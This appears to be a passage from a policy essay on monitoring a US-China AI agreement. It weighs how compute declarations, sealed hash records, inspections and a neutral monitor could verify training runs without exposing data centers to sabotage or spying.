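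Some monitoring hardware might give saboteurs a new way to attack. One design that Scher and Thiergart find especially promising attaches a secure processor to each AI chip, possibly in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. An intruder who could trigger that mechanism remotely could destroy chips without knowing where they are. Baker, Kulp and colleagues urge caution with monitoring tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. That would guard against a deliberate shutdown by one party, but a false tampering alarm could still destroy chips.

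### What the United States and China have agreed

The arrangement Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 requires almost none of this. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He also spoke of "moving from opaque to more transparency", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out export controls on chips.

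Six days later both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with an exchange planned for November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses "AI" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what the two sides would tell each other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

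Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". China's public summary did not list the same subjects. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would require an alert, or what should happen after one.

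The two presidents then met in Shenzhen. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

Nothing in these public accounts suggests that either country must declare a data center, a chip count, a training run or a name. The arrangement therefore gives a saboteur very little information, but it also gives a worried rival little evidence of how large a program is.

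The incident channel might help prevent mistaken retaliation. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If a data center's cooling failed, its government could use the channel to question a rival before retaliating, although a guilty rival would presumably deny everything. But a saboteur who read an alert that a frontier model had malfunctioned and that its owner had shut down the site would learn that the program was in trouble, and perhaps that an attack had worked.

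### Why better monitoring also means better spying

Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, considers a much more demanding agreement. The United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain amount of computation, and would ban any they had not declared. Developers and cloud companies would keep records that would show any tampering. A jointly governed secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. Daley assumes that both countries want warning of each other's progress badly enough to give up some secrecy. A country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to join.

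To check the size of a training run, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data passes between them. The same answers could show how quickly a country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

Even limited reports can reveal a lot when they arrive regularly. Suppose a site reports only the percentage of time its chips were busy each week. If that falls from 90 to 60 percent, something has probably gone wrong, and a saboteur who had just tampered with the site would learn that the attack had worked.

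AI adds to the problem because software that can spot a secret training run could also work out a developer's schedule, by combining a country's official reports with power use, satellite pictures, job advertisements and shipments. A rival can also store the reports and analyze them later with better software, so a state has to consider what its rival could infer in five years as well as now.

Daley expects these problems to reinforce one another. A state that fears exposure shares less information, which leaves its rival less sure that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's government use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the fear of exposure.

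The political part of this argument comes from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. During the test-ban debates, opponents stressed that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Supporters stressed that this was hard to do. Both points were true, but the science did not settle how much risk to accept. An AI agreement would raise similar questions, such as how small a secret training run the monitors must be able to detect.

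Daley's main requirement for such an agreement is "filterability". Monitors should be able to find out whether a state is complying without receiving its other secrets, and the state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. A promise by the monitors to ignore what they see would not be enough. Before the agreement began, specialists would test how much secret information leaked when a monitor asked many questions or combined the answers with other sources. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, which cover far less than a whole agreement would.

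The argument draws on theory and nuclear history because nobody has monitored an AI agreement like this. The loop it describes is not inevitable. Negotiators of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty escaped a similar loop by using a sensor that measured only part of a missile, though it helped that Soviet leaders changed their minds. Better analysis also makes large data centers easier to find without a declaration, so a state loses less by declaring them.

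### Limiting who reads a declaration and how exact it is

A state can give its declaration to other governments without making it public, as the Americans and Soviets did with their START coordinates. Krawec would likewise have data center operators send their hardware lists privately to a verification body, but rates this as hard to achieve soon because no such body exists. Keeping these disclosures private hides unmarked sites from criminals and lone attackers.

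Sharing the list only between governments would not reduce a rival's assurance, but outside groups such as Epoch AI could not catch a false entry, and the public would have to trust officials about whether the other side was complying. Secrecy does not help if the rival itself is the saboteur. It also fails if someone leaks the list, and India's and Pakistan's secret lists from 1999 ended up in print.

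A state can make its disclosures less exact by declaring regional totals instead of individual sites. State A has 1.2 million training chips and could declare 500,000 in the north, 400,000 in the west and 300,000 in the south. State B feared that A had a million chips in one place, and these totals, if true, would rule that out. But B would have no list of buildings to visit, so it would need another way to check the totals.

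Scher and Thiergart describe chips that could prove their approximate location by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds can be at most about 200 kilometers from the server. A circle of that radius covers roughly 126,000 square kilometers, almost the same area over which START let a base's mobile missiles disperse. Using more servers would narrow the area, so the two states would have to agree on a limit. The method fails if someone extracts a chip's secret key, because a machine elsewhere could then answer in its place.

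Totals can also reveal the size of a site by subtraction. Suppose A reports about 500,000 chips in the north. If B knows of two data centers there that hold 100,000 between them, and satellite pictures show only one other large one, B can conclude that the third holds about 400,000. If A publishes new totals every year, B may be able to work out the size of each new site in the same way.

Delayed release can protect facts that go out of date, such as training schedules, but not a building's address. If A reports a 90-day training run 30 days after it ends, nobody can use the dates to attack that run. B learns of the run 120 days after it began, which is soon enough to follow A's general progress but may be too late to respond to a dangerous model. As Daley puts it, a system that detects a banned run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.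 Old dates may also help predict new ones. If A's last three runs began in January, May and September, B can guess when the next will begin.

### Sealed records

A state can commit itself to a record without revealing it. It runs the record through a mathematical function that produces a short code, called a hash, and gives its rival only the code. The rival cannot work backward from the code to the record, but if the state later changes even one digit of the record, the code will no longer match. The rival may challenge some of the records, which the state must then reveal.

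Suppose A seals 1,000 records of how it used its chips, 10 of them false, and its rival B opens 50 at random. The rest stay hidden, including any false ones among them. If B can recognize a false record when it sees one, it has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one. If it opens 200, the chance is about 89 percent. B can therefore gain more assurance only by seeing more of A's records.

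A state could limit what its rival learns by having a computer check the records and report only whether they comply with the agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that rival states could jointly build and guard neutral data centers for such sensitive work. Both states would have to trust the computer, though, and many yes-or-no answers can together reveal detailed information.

A sealed record is not safe if its contents are easy to guess. If it names one of twenty known data centers, B can calculate the code for each name and see which one matches. A can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before sealing it. The seal shows only that A has not changed the record since. The record may have been false from the start, and B would need cameras or sensors to check. A secret data center would produce no records. And if A refused a challenge, B would not know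 why, just as analysts wondered why Saddam kept inspectors out of his palaces.

### Letting inspectors in

Under managed access, A might cover the machines that do unrelated work and lead inspectors along a fixed route. The inspectors could count chips but not photograph the cooling or power equipment. B could not be sure what was under the covers, although A might let it choose a few to lift. The inspectors would still remember where the entrances and guards were. Their instruments might record more than A had agreed to, so A would want to examine them or supply its own, and B would then worry that A had altered the instruments.

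Interviews could follow the same principle. B might ask to speak to someone who schedules training runs, without naming a person, and the interviewers could leave names out of their notes. But B could not choose its own witness, and A might send someone who had rehearsed the answers. An intelligence service might also identify the person from a face or a voice.

An inspection reveals fewer military secrets if no military work happens at the site. Daley points out that the same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, research, intelligence analysis and the armed forces. If A moved the military and intelligence work elsewhere, it could open the commercial site to inspectors with less risk, and an enemy would have a weaker legal case for bombing it.

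But B would learn nothing about the military sites, where A could carry out a banned training run. If B mainly fears A's armed forces, it may not accept that gap. A list of closed sites would also tell B which data centers the armed forces use. And the separation between military and commercial sites might not last, because a military customer can send work to a commercial data center over a network without moving any chips.

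### A neutral monitor

A monitor that belonged to neither state could keep the details secret and tell B only whether A was complying. But B would have to accept the verdict without seeing the evidence, which would be hard for a government that thinks its survival may be at stake.

Pairs of states have seldom relied on outside inspectors. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. In treaties with more members, international bodies provided the inspectors in about 47 percent of cases. These figures show which arrangements states chose, and those may not be the ones that worked best.

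Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international inspectorate for an AI treaty with many members, partly because governments would find it harder to dismiss its findings as political. They also found that international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Remote monitoring reduces visits but produces the kind of continuous data that worries Daley.

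A neutral monitor would hold many countries' secrets in one place, so spies would try to infiltrate it, as they did with the UN's inspectors in Iraq and with the IAEA. Staffing would be a particular problem for an AI monitor. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who took a job at one of these companies would bring knowledge of its competitors.

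The monitor might also find it hard to act on its suspicions. States seldom ask for a special inspection when a great power protects the suspect, so Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing data to trigger inspections automatically. In an agreement between the United States and China, the suspect would itself be a great power and could refuse the inspection.

### One training run, declared in full and with a filter

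Suppose State A is about to start a large training run. It could tell State B everything about the run, or send a filtered declaration that combines several of these protections.

| | Full declaration | Filtered declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The address | The region |
| Chips | 400,000, a third of A's training capacity | Fewer than 500,000 |
| Computation | 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations | Less than 2 × 10²⁷ operations |
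| Dates | March 3, for 90 days | Some time in the next six months, with exact dates sealed until a month after the run |
| Equipment | A full inventory, including cooling and spare parts | Nothing |
| People | Twenty names | Job descriptions only |
| Who checks | B's own inspectors | A neutral monitor, which also confirms that copies of the model exist at other sites |

The computation figure assumes that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40 percent of the time. On the same assumptions, the million chips that B feared would perform 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, well over the filtered limit. But stopping them after 58 days would keep the total under that limit, so the limit on computation would not reassure B without the limit on chips.

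B is told in both declarations that A is not using a million chips, but B would trust its own inspectors more than the monitor. Suppose B initially sees a 50 percent chance that A is about to reach AGI with a million chips. B thinks its own inspectors would miss that many chips 2 percent of the time and the monitor would miss them 10 percent of the time. A reassuring report from B's inspectors would lower B's estimate to about 2 percent, and one from the monitor would lower it to about 9 percent.

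In the earlier calculation, B multiplied 100 by the chance that A was close to AGI and by the chance that an attack would work, and attacked if the result was more than 15. With no declaration, the result was 20, so B attacked. Suppose the full declaration raises the chance that an attack would work from 40 to 60 percent, and the filtered one raises it to 45 percent. The result then falls to about 1 with the full declaration and about 4 with the filtered one, so B holds back either way. With these numbers, B would attack after the filtered declaration only if it thought the monitor would miss a million chips more than half the time.

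A saboteur who has already decided to attack would learn much more from the full declaration, which identifies the building, the hardest equipment to replace and twenty people to approach. The filtered declaration still helps a little. Suppose the saboteur has the catalogue of twenty large data centers from the earlier example, and only three are in the right region and of the right size for the run. Although no single entry identifies the correct building, the chance of choosing it rises from 5 percent to 33 percent, compared with 100 percent under the full declaration.

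The filter protects equipment and people better than the building, because the saboteur has no list of spare parts or key staff to compare with the declaration. Confirmed copies might also make an attack seem less worthwhile.

### What no filter can hide

A very large data center is visible from above, and its cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how much power it uses. Leaving it off a declaration would do little to protect it, and a rival that found it in satellite pictures might take the omission as a sign of cheating. Suppliers know what they have sold to a program, whatever its government declares. The release of a new model shows that a training run has ended.

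Filters also cannot hide a fact that the agreement is meant to establish. Daley wants to separate the evidence of compliance from the secrets around it, but sometimes the evidence is itself the secret. If B insists on knowing which building is carrying out A's largest permitted training run, and A answers truthfully, B learns which building to attack. A can then protect the program only by making that building easier to defend or less important, for example by keeping copies of the model and enough spare chips somewhere else.
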